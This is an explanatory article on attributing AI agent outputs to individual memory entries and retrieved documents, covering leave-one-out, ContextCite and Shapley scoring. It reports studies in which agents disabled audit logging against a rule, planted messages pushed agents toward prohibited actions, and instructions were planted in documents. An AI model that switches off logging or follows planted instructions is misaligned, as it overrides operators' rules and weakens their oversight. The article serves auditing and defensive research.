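# Tracing an AI agent's outputs to individual memories and retrieved documents

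## Agent memory, retrieved documents and what it means to attribute an output

Context attribution scores each piece of text in a language model's input by how responsible it was for the model's output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) sets out the problem for question answering and summarising, where the input contains an article or a few documents. The problem is harder for AI agents, which act on notes from their own earlier tasks as well as documents from a search. When an agent does something harmful, or becomes markedly better at something dangerous, its operators will want to know which pieces of stored text caused the change and whether deleting them would reverse it.

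### From a past task to the model's input

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the latest observation, produces an action (a reply, a web search, a command for a computer), receives the result, and repeats until the task ends. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and in the systems discussed here the weights don't change afterwards. The model therefore carries nothing over from one task to the next by itself, so developers add a *memory store*, a collection of text entries that sits outside the model and persists between tasks.

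The model almost never reads the whole store. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, use one symbol for the full store and another for the part that the agent retrieves at a given step, and attribution depends on keeping the two apart. Let $M$ be the store, $q$ the query (the question or task in hand) and $R(q, M)$ the retrieved set, meaning the entries that the system picks out of $M$ for $q$. The output is then

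$$y = f(q, R(q, M)),$$

where $f$ stands for the model together with its fixed instructions. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so $y$ is one draw out of many possible outputs, and a second run on the same input may come out differently.

Suppose a coding agent spends an afternoon on a failing test suite before discovering that the tests fail unless a database is already running. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes the usual design for getting such a discovery to the model a week later. The system splits the interaction history into windows (single turns, sessions or topics), and a language model with a fixed prompt extracts the key facts from each window. The store would therefore hold a short sentence in the model's own wording, "start the database before running the tests", rather than the afternoon's transcript.

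The system may later change or delete the entry. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) stresses that a well-designed system not only appends entries but also summarises them, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes entries. By the following week, the sentence about the database may be half of a longer note on the project's set-up.

The system then selects entries, commonly by converting each one into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and taking the $K$ entries closest to the query. Similarity in meaning is a rough guide to usefulness. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?", when the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, not the sentence most similar to the question. For this reason, some systems rewrite the query before searching.

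Finally, the system joins the chosen entries to the query and passes the result to the model. All the text the model receives is its *context*, and the database note is now one line of it. An entry that retrieval left out cannot affect this output directly. It can still have an indirect effect if the agent read it earlier, because what an agent reads affects what it does and what it later writes to the store. Du calls memory brittle because one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

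Retrieved documents are handled the same way as memories from the selection step onward. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the system searches a collection that other people wrote, such as a set of manuals or Wikipedia, and places the best matches in the context. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish RAG from agent memory because classical RAG draws on a static collection, while an agent keeps adding to its store from its own experience. They concede that the boundary has blurred. The difference hardly matters when the agent produces an output, because a manual page and a note the agent wrote are both text in the context. Either can be a *source*, the unit that receives a score.

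The retrieval log lists exactly which entries the model saw, but these are only candidates for attribution because the model may not have used them. In *Experience Makes Skillful* (2026), the system writes retrieved skills into a medical agent's prompt at every step of a task, and the agent may adopt, ignore or override each one. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests separately whether an agent can recall a stored preference and whether it acts on it. In the paper's illustration, the agent remembers the user's pollen allergy but plans a spring outing that doesn't take it into account.

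### What the entries contain

Memory stores hold several kinds of text, and attribution works differently for each. The simplest kind is the *stored fact*. In Du's example, a user corrects an agent's date format on three separate days, and the store then holds the single line "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". If a later output depends on that line, attribution can trace the output to the line. Tracing it further, to the three corrections, would require a record of how the entry was created.

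A *record of a past run* keeps what the agent saw and did, step by step, with little editing. Hu and colleagues call this case-based memory and value its fidelity, which lets the agent imitate a run that worked. But these records are long, and one may contain a useful fact, a sound method and several wrong turns, which a single score for the whole record does not distinguish. Cohen-Wang and colleagues let the investigator choose whether to score documents, paragraphs, sentences or even words, and mostly use sentences themselves.

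*Distilled rules* generalise over many runs. In another of Du's examples, an agent that has handled hundreds of returns for a shop might condense them into the rule that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for an express replacement. The last type is *reusable code*. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves each verified routine as a runnable program with a plain-language description, and combines these programs for new tasks. Code can act on the world when the agent runs it, so a method applied only to the model's text will detect the decision to call a program but miss what the program then does.

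These kinds of memory overlap in practice. The same technical detail can appear as a fact, in a recorded run and in a comment inside a program. Hu and colleagues also describe systems that hold memory in the model's weights or internal numerical states, where no one can remove a single item by hand. The methods that follow apply to text entries, which an investigator can remove one at a time.

### Scoring an output that has already happened

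A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a context $C$, a query $q$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$,

$$p(y \mid C, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C, q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

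An investigator can therefore test whether a note mattered by feeding the recorded response back to the model with the note removed from the context, then reading off the probability the model now gives each recorded token. This avoids rerunning the agent, which might not give a comparable answer.

Suppose the tokens of a three-token answer had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.36. Removing one note lowers the second token's probability to 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, so the product falls to 0.09. The recorded answer is now a quarter as likely, entirely because of the second token. Researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, because the product over several hundred tokens is minute. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the method to a single statement within a response by multiplying only the probabilities of that statement's tokens, each conditional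 on everything the model had written before that token.

What this measures is the probability of a particular wording. If the recorded answer becomes unlikely, the model may have switched to a different answer, or it may now express the same answer in other words. Where a task has a right and a wrong outcome, there is an alternative that avoids the problem. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, give each output a correctness score $r(y)$ between 0 and 1, and define the value of a set of entries $S$ as the average score that the agent earns when its context holds just those entries:

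$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y)\,], \quad y \sim p(\cdot \mid q, S).$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the random draws of $y$. Estimating $v(S)$ requires running the agent on $S$, often several times, which takes far more compute than scoring a recorded text. But $v(S)$ measures success, which is what an operator worried about a dangerous skill cares about.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

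In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that two research communities were using the word "attribution" for unrelated techniques, which they named corroborative and contributive attribution.

*Corroborative* attribution identifies sources that support the statements in an output. A source corroborates a statement if the statement follows from it, paraphrases it, or appears in it word for word. This comparison doesn't involve the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had produced it.

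*Contributive* attribution identifies sources that caused the output, so whether a source counts depends on the model. Worledge and colleagues first defined it for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the source. In an appendix, they extended it to text in the context, by comparison with what the model would have produced without that text. This comparison takes much less computation, because an investigator can simply remove the source and run the model again, a procedure known as *ablation*.

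A source can change the output in ways that don't matter, so the definition needs a standard for which differences count. One proposal borrows the corroborative test and checks whether the answer produced without the source still implies the original claim. In its example, a model answers a question about the moon's diameter with "3,475 kilometers". If the answer without the source is "3,475,000 meters", it still implies the original claim, so the source made no contribution. If the answer is "At least 3,000 kilometers", it no longer implies that claim, so the source did contribute. A measure based on the probability of the exact wording could easily show a contribution in both cases.

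Corroborative and contributive attribution differ most clearly when a model misreads a document, a case that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use to motivate their work. Suppose a page gives 1931 as the year work on a bridge began and 1934 as the year it opened, and the model writes that the bridge opened in 1931. If the model no longer makes this false statement when the page is removed, then the page caused the statement, even though it contradicts it. A corroborative method would find no support for the statement in the context, whereas a contributive method would identify the page, which is where someone correcting the error needs to look.

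A document can also support an answer without having influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, and cites a document that says so. The model very probably knew this from training, so it might have given the same answer without the document. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

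One experiment tested how often a model cites text that it did not need. It used Command R+, which Cohere trained to give cited answers, and questions from a public dataset. Short phrases from the model's answers, such as "Emperor penguin", were each added to the end of some other document, and the questions were run again. The phrase alone is not evidence for the answer, so a citation to the altered document suggests that the model was matching words. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the document was a random one, in 57% when the model had earlier judged it relevant without citing it, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

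The paper's abstract overstates the 57% by presenting it as a share of citations, when it is the rate at which one kind of planted document was cited. Wallat and colleagues also tested only one model, and they assumed that the planted phrase didn't change where the answer really came from, which they say they did not verify. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a correct-looking citation can come from word matching, which makes such citations a poor basis for deciding what to delete.

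### Four entries and fifty points

The following example is invented, and the later sections return to it. An agent works through a fixed set of simulated security tasks. At first its memory store is empty and it succeeds on 10% of them. It then accumulates experience, and on the same set its success rate rises to 60%. The store now holds four entries:

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| A | a note of a technical detail |
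| B | a second note of the same technical detail |
| C | a general procedure |
| D | a preference about formatting |

The agent succeeds on 60% of the tasks when C is present together with A or B (or both), and on 10% otherwise. In the notation above, with $v(S)$ now averaged over all the tasks,

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 60\% & \text{if } C \in S \text{ and } (A \in S \text{ or } B \in S), \\ 10\% & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

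In this simplified example, retrieval returns all four entries for every task, and there are enough tasks that chance plays no role. The model's weights never change, as in the kind of agent that *Metis* (2026) studies, whose memory starts empty and grows over time. The 10% is therefore the model's score without the memory store, and the other 50 points come from the store.

Corroborative attribution offers little help with those 50 points. If the agent writes out the technical detail during a task, A and B support it equally well, whichever one the model drew on. A success rate is not a statement, so no entry can support it. Which entry is responsible for the 50 points and which should be deleted are both contributive questions. Answering the first may not settle the second, because an operator can divide responsibility among the entries in any proportion but can only keep or delete each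 one.

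## Leave-one-out: what changes when one memory is removed

The simplest ablation removes one source from the context, leaves everything else in place and measures the change in the output. That change is the source's *leave-one-out score*. The score can be based either on the output the model has already produced or on new outputs.

### The old output and the new ones

Let the context $C$ consist of sources $s_1, \dots, s_n$. For a recorded response $y$ to a query $q$, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of source $s_i$ as

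$$\tau_i = \log p(y \mid C, q) - \log p(y \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, q),$$

where $C \setminus \{s_i\}$ is the context without $s_i$. In the three-token example above, removing one note cut the probability of the answer from 0.36 to 0.09, so the note scores $\log 0.36 - \log 0.09 = \log 4$, or about 1.39. A score near zero means that the recorded answer is about as likely without the source. A negative score means that the source was making it less likely.

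The other form needs a behaviour that someone can recognise in an output, such as a correct answer or a command that switches off a log. If $v(C)$ is the share of fresh outputs that show the behaviour, the score is

$$\Delta_i = v(C) - v(C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

Either of the two forms can show a large change when the other shows a small one. Suppose that removing a formatting preference changes how the agent writes every date. A long recorded answer full of dates becomes much less probable, but the agent solves the task as often as before. In other cases, a single token may determine which action the agent takes. Halving that token's probability halves the rate of the action but lowers the recorded answer's log-probability by only 0.69, which is easy to miss next to the larger drops that changes in wording can cause.

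Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, measured both quantities on 450 tasks in which an agent chooses its next action. They added one statement that pointed to a different action and was labeled as untrusted. The models' support for the correct choice fell by 1.1 on a log-odds scale, enough to cut the odds of a one-token choice to about a third. The error rate, which was measured with one additional model, rose only from 6.7% to 9.5%. Presumably most of the correct choices started with high enough odds to remain the top choice after a threefold drop.

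Operators care about the rate, but it is noisy. With ten fresh outputs, its standard error can reach 16 percentage points, which hides small effects. For agents that exchange messages, *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) first computes a score at the token where the agent commits to an action. The score compares the probability of that action, summed over its common wordings, with the probability of a specified alternative, so it depends much less on wording. The paper then uses fresh outputs to test any effect the score suggests.

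### One more pass for every source

Computing $\tau_i$ for all $n$ sources takes $n + 1$ passes through the model, one with the full context and one with each source removed. If each sentence is a source, a context of several hundred sentences needs several hundred passes. Before 2024, many researchers considered exact leave-one-out scores impractical for large models.

AttriBoT makes leave-one-out scores practical to compute by combining several shortcuts. The first reuses the model's internal calculations for text that comes before the removed passage. When the tenth paragraph is removed, for example, the calculations for the first nine stay the same. This saves about half the arithmetic in theory and made scoring 1.6 times faster in practice, with almost identical results. The second shortcut scores large units before small ones. For a document of ten paragraphs, it removes each paragraph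 in turn, keeps the two with the highest scores, and scores individual sentences only within those two. The third gives the large model's recorded response to a smaller model of the same family and uses the smaller model's scores. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with the originals, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Together, the shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster, at which point scoring a response took a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

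Liu and colleagues judged the shortcuts mainly by how well they reproduced the large model's exact leave-one-out scores. Their results therefore support the approximation but don't establish whether leave-one-out identifies the right sources. The shortcuts are also less useful for estimating the rate, because a smaller model is a poor substitute for the large one when predicting what the large one will do. Without a substitute, an agent with forty memory entries needs 820 complete runs, twenty with each entry removed and twenty with all of them present.

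### Three zeros out of four

In the four-entry example, removing A leaves B and C in place, so the success rate stays at 60% and A scores 0. B also scores 0, because A remains when B is removed. D, the formatting preference, scores 0 because it has no effect on the success rate. Removing C drops the rate to 10%, so C scores 50 points.

A and D therefore have the same score, although D is irrelevant and A holds a technical detail that the agent needs, from either A or B, to get any of the gain. Removing A and B together lowers the rate to 10%. This is *redundancy*, where several sources can each produce the same effect, so removing one changes little. The individual scores don't reveal the redundancy. They add up to 50 points, exactly the gain, so checking the total wouldn't reveal it either.

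An operator who tidies the store by deleting every entry with a zero score deletes A, B and D, which destroys the capability even though only C had a nonzero score. An operator who wants to remove the capability can do so by deleting C. But if C is a general procedure the agent needs for harmless tasks, and the technical detail is the hazardous part, the scores give the operator no reason to look at A or B.

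AttriBoT's second shortcut has the same problem because it assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The two had a correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia pages. The assumption is less likely to hold in a memory store where an agent has written down the same lesson three times. If A and B are in the same paragraph, the paragraph scores 50 points and the two notes score 0 each. If they are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score 0, and the method may discard both before it examines any sentences. If it keeps only one of them along with C, the note in that paragraph scores the full 50 points because its duplicate is no longer in the context.

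A second measurement can separate some of these cases. Chidichimo calls the leave-one-out score a source's *necessity*, the support that disappears when the source is removed from the full set $M$, and adds a measure of *sufficiency*, the support that the source supplies when it is the only one present:

$$\delta_i = v(M) - v(M \setminus \{i\}), \qquad s_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing).$$

Chidichimo computes necessity and sufficiency from log-odds, but the same method works with success rates. If either of two notes would be enough by itself, each has high sufficiency and no necessity, so measuring both shows that the notes are redundant. Each note has high necessity and no sufficiency if the agent needs both.

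The four-entry store is harder than either case. A produces no gain by itself because the agent also needs C, so its sufficiency is 0. Its necessity is also 0. D has the same two scores, so only tests on combinations can distinguish A from D. The minimal sets that produce the gain are {A, C} and {B, C}, and the minimal sets whose removal eliminates it are {C} and {A, B}. Chidichimo explains an outcome using all the sources that appear in any of these minimal sets, here A, B and C, and recommends deleting the smallest set whose removal eliminates the outcome, here C alone.

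### Overdetermined effects

Philosophers call an effect *overdetermined* when it has more than one cause, each sufficient on its own. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the standard example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Simply asking whether the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw therefore leads to the wrong conclusion that she didn't cause it to break. The leave-one-out score applies the same test to text, so it can miss a memory's influence in the same way.

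Their remedy is to let other facts change first. A candidate counts as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some number of other changes (subject to conditions that rule out spurious cases), and its *degree of responsibility* is

$$\frac{1}{N + 1},$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of changes that makes the outcome depend on it. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive already, so $N = 0$ and each of those voters has degree 1. In an 11–0 victory, five other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, and the degree is 1/6.

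For the store, the outcome is that the agent has the higher success rate. Removing C alone changes this outcome. Removing A changes it only after B has been removed, which is one prior change, so A's degree is 1/2. Removing D makes no difference, whichever other memories are deleted.

| Entry | Necessity | Sufficiency | Degree of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
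| C | 50 points | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The degree distinguishes A from D. Chockler and Halpern also suggest using it to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If three components can each do a job, each has degree 1/3 and the system survives the loss of any two. That tolerance makes a capability harder to remove, because an entry with degree 1/3 becomes decisive only after two other changes. Computing the degree requires a search through combinations, which in general is at least as hard as the classic intractable problems of computer science. An alternative is to average an entry's effect over many combinations.

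The degree of responsibility also depends on how the investigator describes the causes. If the description says only that either throw is enough to break the bottle, Suzy and Billy each have degree 1/2. Chockler and Halpern prefer a more detailed description, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's never hits anything. Billy's degree is then 0, and Suzy's is 1, or 1/2 if one refuses to consider a situation in which Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a 2014 restatement of the theory, accepts that there need not be one right model.

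The same ambiguity applies to the notes. The model may take the detail from A and ignore B, or it may draw on both. The success rate for every subset of entries would be the same either way, so deleting whole entries can't show which is happening. An operator deciding what to delete doesn't need to know, because getting rid of the detail requires removing both notes in either case.

### Deleting messages singly and in groups

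The importance of redundancy depends on how often stored text repeats itself. Chidichimo's experiments bear on this, although most of them remove messages between agents rather than the memory entries an operator would remove. The controlled part used 2,520 conversations containing planted messages that favoured a prohibited action, such as switching off an audit log. The arrangements included a single message, pairs or triples that worked only together, and pairs or triples that repeated one another. The analysis kept the 1,670 conversations in which the model leaned towards the action and the messages had increased that leaning.

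The method shortlists up to eight messages using their individual scores and two searches, one that restores deleted messages and one that adds messages to an empty conversation. It tests all combinations of these messages (at most 256) and picks the smallest set whose removal eliminates at least 70% of the support the messages had added. It then reruns the deciding agent twenty times on the reduced conversation.

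The agent committed the violation in 93% of reruns with nothing removed. That rate fell to 45% after deleting the one message with the highest necessity, to 6% after deleting the selected group, and to 88% after deleting the same number of messages at random. The gap between single and group deletion was widest where the plants were redundant. For pairs, the best single deletion lowered the rate from 99% to 81%, while group deletion lowered it to 7%. For triples, the best single deletion had no measurable effect, leaving the rate at 99%, while group deletion lowered it to 10%.

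A more telling result comes from conversations that the agents wrote themselves, where nobody had planted any repetition. In a simulated software deployment, agents disabled logging in 503 of 2,400 decisions, despite a rule that it stay on, and 485 of these qualified for analysis. The method classified 61% of the 485 as redundant, 17% as mixed (the pattern of the four-entry store) and 5% as needing several messages jointly. In the redundant conversations, agents still broke the rule 93% of the time after the message with the highest necessity was deleted. Agents that discuss a task repeat one another, and an agent that writes notes on similar tasks week after week probably repeats itself too.

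The setting closest to agent memory was Among Us, a deduction game in which players try to vote out hidden impostors. The removable units were a player's observations, previous reasoning and condensed memory. Across 130 mistaken votes against innocent players, deleting the selected group of units cut how often the player repeated the vote from 89% to 39%, but 63% of the new votes still went to an innocent player. The same procedure also weakened correct decisions, cutting repetition of 266 correct votes from 92% to 54%.

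One reason for caution about the method is that Chidichimo works for and holds equity in Artificial Societies, the company that funded the study. The group of messages the method selected was also often effective but incomplete. For redundant pairs in tasks held back from tuning, it matched the planted messages exactly in only 65% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, identified the planted messages exactly in 2,516 of the 2,520 conversations by reading the transcripts, without any deletions. In the conversations that agents wrote themselves, deleting the messages it listed as supporting reduced violations to 9%, the same as the group method, but required 5.4 deletions per case rather than 2.7. It also restored correct task decisions somewhat more often.

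### A stale memory that loses, for now

A source can also score zero because the agent relies on a stronger one. Liao and colleagues describe an email agent that has to send a contract to Alice. Its context holds the result of a trusted directory lookup, a stale memory with a different recipient, and an untrusted note with yet another. The agent follows the lookup and sends the contract to the right address. Removing the stale memory doesn't change what the agent does, so the memory's score by behaviour is 0. If the lookup is missing next time, the agent may send the contract to the recipient in the stale memory.

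That story is schematic, but the experiment tests for the pattern it describes. Each task had eight removable pieces of context. For each decision, the researchers labelled each piece as authorised and supporting the correct choice, unauthorised and competing with it, or neutral. They then compared three contexts. The full context held everything, the mixed context lacked one piece of authorised evidence, and the clean context lacked that piece and all the unauthorised competitors. If the agent is right in the full context, wrong in the mixed one and right again in the clean one, the removed evidence was outweighing the competitors in the full context.

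In one observed case about airline baggage, the user authorises two bags, but an old stored preference is for four. With everything in the context, the small model Qwen3-4B answers two. Removing the user's authorisation changes the answer to four, and removing the old preference as well changes it back to two. A leave-one-out test that removed only the old preference and checked the agent's behaviour would start from a correct answer and very probably find no effect.

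The full pattern appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, and in 0.5% to 4.1% depending on the model. Liao and colleagues built the tasks to contain conflicts, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in deployed agents. The clean context removes all the competitors at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one was responsible. Counting every case where the mixed and clean contexts led to different choices raises the figure to 24.6%. But some of those contexts no longer held enough information to determine the answer, and a change of choice there may mean little.

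An investigator has to test for this kind of masking differently than for redundancy. A and B push the agent in the same direction, so deleting both reveals their effect. The baggage preference pushes against the evidence that overrides it, so the investigator has to delete that evidence first. Masked errors matter in a memory store because retrieval picks a new set of entries for every query, and that set can include the error without the correction.

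### When the model already knew the answer

The model's weights can also contain the information in a note, and a leave-one-out test can't remove it from there. If a retrieved page and the model's training both supply the same date, the model can still give that date without the page, so the page's leave-one-out score may be close to zero.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test whether a claim came from the retrieved passages or from the model's weights by editing the passages instead of removing them, as leave-one-out would. They choose a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. If the model repeats the false value, it relied on the context, and if it repeats the original, it relied on its weights. When the passages were changed to say the Seljuk Empire began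 in 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. When the passages were changed to date the first iPhone to 1967, it wrote 1967. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could decide came from the weights.

These labels let us test whether an attribution score can identify which claims came from the weights, given the edited passages and the answer the model wrote after reading them. Abbas and colleagues report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen claim from the weights as more likely to have come from the weights than a randomly chosen claim from the context. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

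Methods that remove or isolate whole passages averaged between 0.59 and 0.67 over the six models. Leave-one-out averaged about 0.61, and a sufficiency score did best among these methods at 0.67. ContextCite, tested on only one model, scored 0.51. The best results overall, at 0.79, came from comparing the model's probabilities with and without the retrieved passages, only at the token carrying the disputed value. Removing the passages changes little for a date the model learned in training, but makes the model much less certain of a date it took from them.

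Part of the advantage comes from measuring only the token that carries the date. A sentence has roughly a dozen tokens. If the date token's log-probability falls by 3.6 when the passages are removed and the others stay level, the average over twelve tokens falls by only 0.3, and small random shifts in the other eleven can hide that drop. Comparing whole sentences with and without all the passages gave 0.67 to 0.70, so measuring the single token adds about 0.1. A smaller part comes from removing every passage at once, because under leave-one-out the remaining passages can still supply the same date.

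The figure of 0.79 overstates the method's performance, because the experiment specified which token to examine. When the method had to scan every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The contrast detects whether the model could produce a value without the passages, which is only weak evidence that it did so in its answer. Of 220 claims for which the model could produce the value without passages, it still followed the edited passage in 191.

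Editing text may still be more informative where deletion reaches its limit. An investigator could change the technical detail in note A, leave B alone, and see which version the agent uses. But the result would depend on the edit. When Abbas and colleagues moved a date by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B kept its original answer in 4.6% of cases. When they moved it by 120 to 200 years, it did so in 16.3%. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have been relying on the page before the edit.

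For a capability gain, a simpler way to check for prior knowledge is to run the agent with an empty store. In the four-entry example, that run reaches only 10%, so prior knowledge can't explain A's score of zero. If it had reached 60%, the zeros would correctly indicate that the notes contributed nothing, and deleting them would not change the capability.

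## Removing many memories at random: ContextCite and Shapley values

Notes A and B both score zero because a leave-one-out test never removes them together. Suppose an investigator instead removes a random half of the entries and repeats this many times. Some of the remaining sets will contain C but not B, and in those sets adding A raises the success rate from 10% to 60%. ContextCite and two older measures from game theory, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, all score a source by averaging its effect over many subsets.

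### From random deletions to a score

ContextCite starts from a recorded response, as the leave-one-out score $\tau_i$ does. It splits the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and flips a fair coin for each one to decide whether it stays. A vector $v$ of ones and zeros records which sources stay. The language model then computes the probability $f(v)$ of the recorded response given the shortened context. The method repeats this $n$ times with fresh coin flips.

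Next, it converts each probability to a logit,

$$g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}.$$

A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a sum of weights can take any value, and so can a logit. This makes the logit a better target for a linear model,

$$\hat{g}(v) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i.$$

ContextCite chooses $b$ and the weights to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl(g(v_j) - \hat{g}(v_j)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

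The first sum measures how badly the linear model fits the observed logits. The second penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Statisticians call this procedure LASSO. The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$, an estimate of how much the logit rises when that source is present.

In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 ablations are enough to score all of them. Leave-one-out would need 99 passes. Without the LASSO penalty, infinitely many sets of 98 weights would fit the 32 measurements perfectly. The penalty favours solutions with few nonzero weights, which is appropriate if the response depends on only a few sentences. In the Antarctica example it depended mainly on two. On a summarising task and a question-answering task, there were also usually only a few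 sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more.

A simplified case shows why so few ablations can be enough. Suppose exactly one of the 98 sentences matters and there is no noise. After each ablation, the probability of the response shows whether that sentence was present or removed. Any other sentence has an even chance of matching it each time, so after ten ablations the expected number of other sentences that have matched every time is 97/1,024, or about 0.09. Doubling the number of sentences requires only one more ablation. With $k$ relevant sources out of $d$ and some noise, the required number of ablations grows in proportion to $k \log d$. A response that drew on thirty sentences would therefore need many more ablations than one that drew on two.

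According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 ablations take 32 times as much compute as generating the response. The ablations can run in parallel, and the same set can be reused for every statement in the response.

### Testing the scores

An investigator can test scores by deleting the highest-scoring sources. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ sources with the highest scores. The *top-k log-probability drop* is

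$$\log p(y \mid C, q) - \log p(y \mid C \setminus T_k, q),$$

and a larger drop means that the method found sources that mattered more. For $k = 1$, no method can beat exact leave-one-out, because leave-one-out chooses the single source whose removal causes the largest drop. For larger $k$ it can lose, since it may overlook sources that matter only as a group.

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) measures how well the scores predict the effects of arbitrary deletions. The investigator draws new random subsets of the sources, adds up the scores in each subset, and measures the probability of the response given that subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities. It equals 1 if the scores rank the subsets correctly, even if the predicted effect sizes are wrong.

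Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, a gradient method and a measure of text similarity, and using up to 256 could improve it further. Results were weaker when the sources were single words, perhaps because a statement depends on many words at once and the words depend on one another.

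The ContextCite paper also tests whether the method gives the highest score to instructions planted in documents. Its summary reports that this happened more than 95% of the time, but the detailed results are 90% for handwritten instructions to Phi-3-mini, 85% for strings that a search procedure had tuned against the same model, and 90 out of 91 for a tuned attack on Llama-3-8B. Each Phi-3-mini set had only about twenty cases, so one miss changes the rate by roughly five points. One miss is debatable. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted string. The model refused even without the string.

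These results date from 2024 and come from small models, and Llama-3-8B accepts only 8,192 tokens of context. Later comparisons have been less favourable to ContextCite. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) tested several methods in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, using questions with five short documents each. LIME, the older linear method that ContextCite adapts, did about as well as their approximations of the Shapley value, and all of these did far better than ContextCite. Randl and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that the other methods scored each output token separately, while ContextCite scored the whole response. This fits the finding by Abbas and colleagues that measuring the single token in dispute improves attribution. Because LIME is also linear, its better result suggests that the linear fit was not ContextCite's main problem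 in that test.

Random deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence changes "he" from Charlie to John. This should affect short, self-contained memory entries less than sentences from an article, but it could affect a recorded run more if each step refers to the one before.

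### Shapley and Banzhaf values of the four entries

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For a memory store, imagine adding the entries to an empty context one at a time, and crediting each entry with the change in success rate at the moment it arrives. An entry's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. D never changes anything, so only the order of A, B and C matters:

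| Order of arrival | Entry that raises the rate from 10% to 60% |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C gets the 50 points in four orders out of six, so its value is 33.3. A and B get them in one order each, so each has a value of 8.3. The values sum to 50, the whole gain, as Shapley values always do. In general, for $n$ entries that form the store $M$,

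$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the entries in $S$ arrive before $i$. The Shapley value is the only measure that always divides up the full gain, treats interchangeable entries alike, gives nothing to an entry that never has an effect, and adds up correctly when someone combines two tasks.

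The *Banzhaf value* drops the orders and takes a plain average over subsets:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

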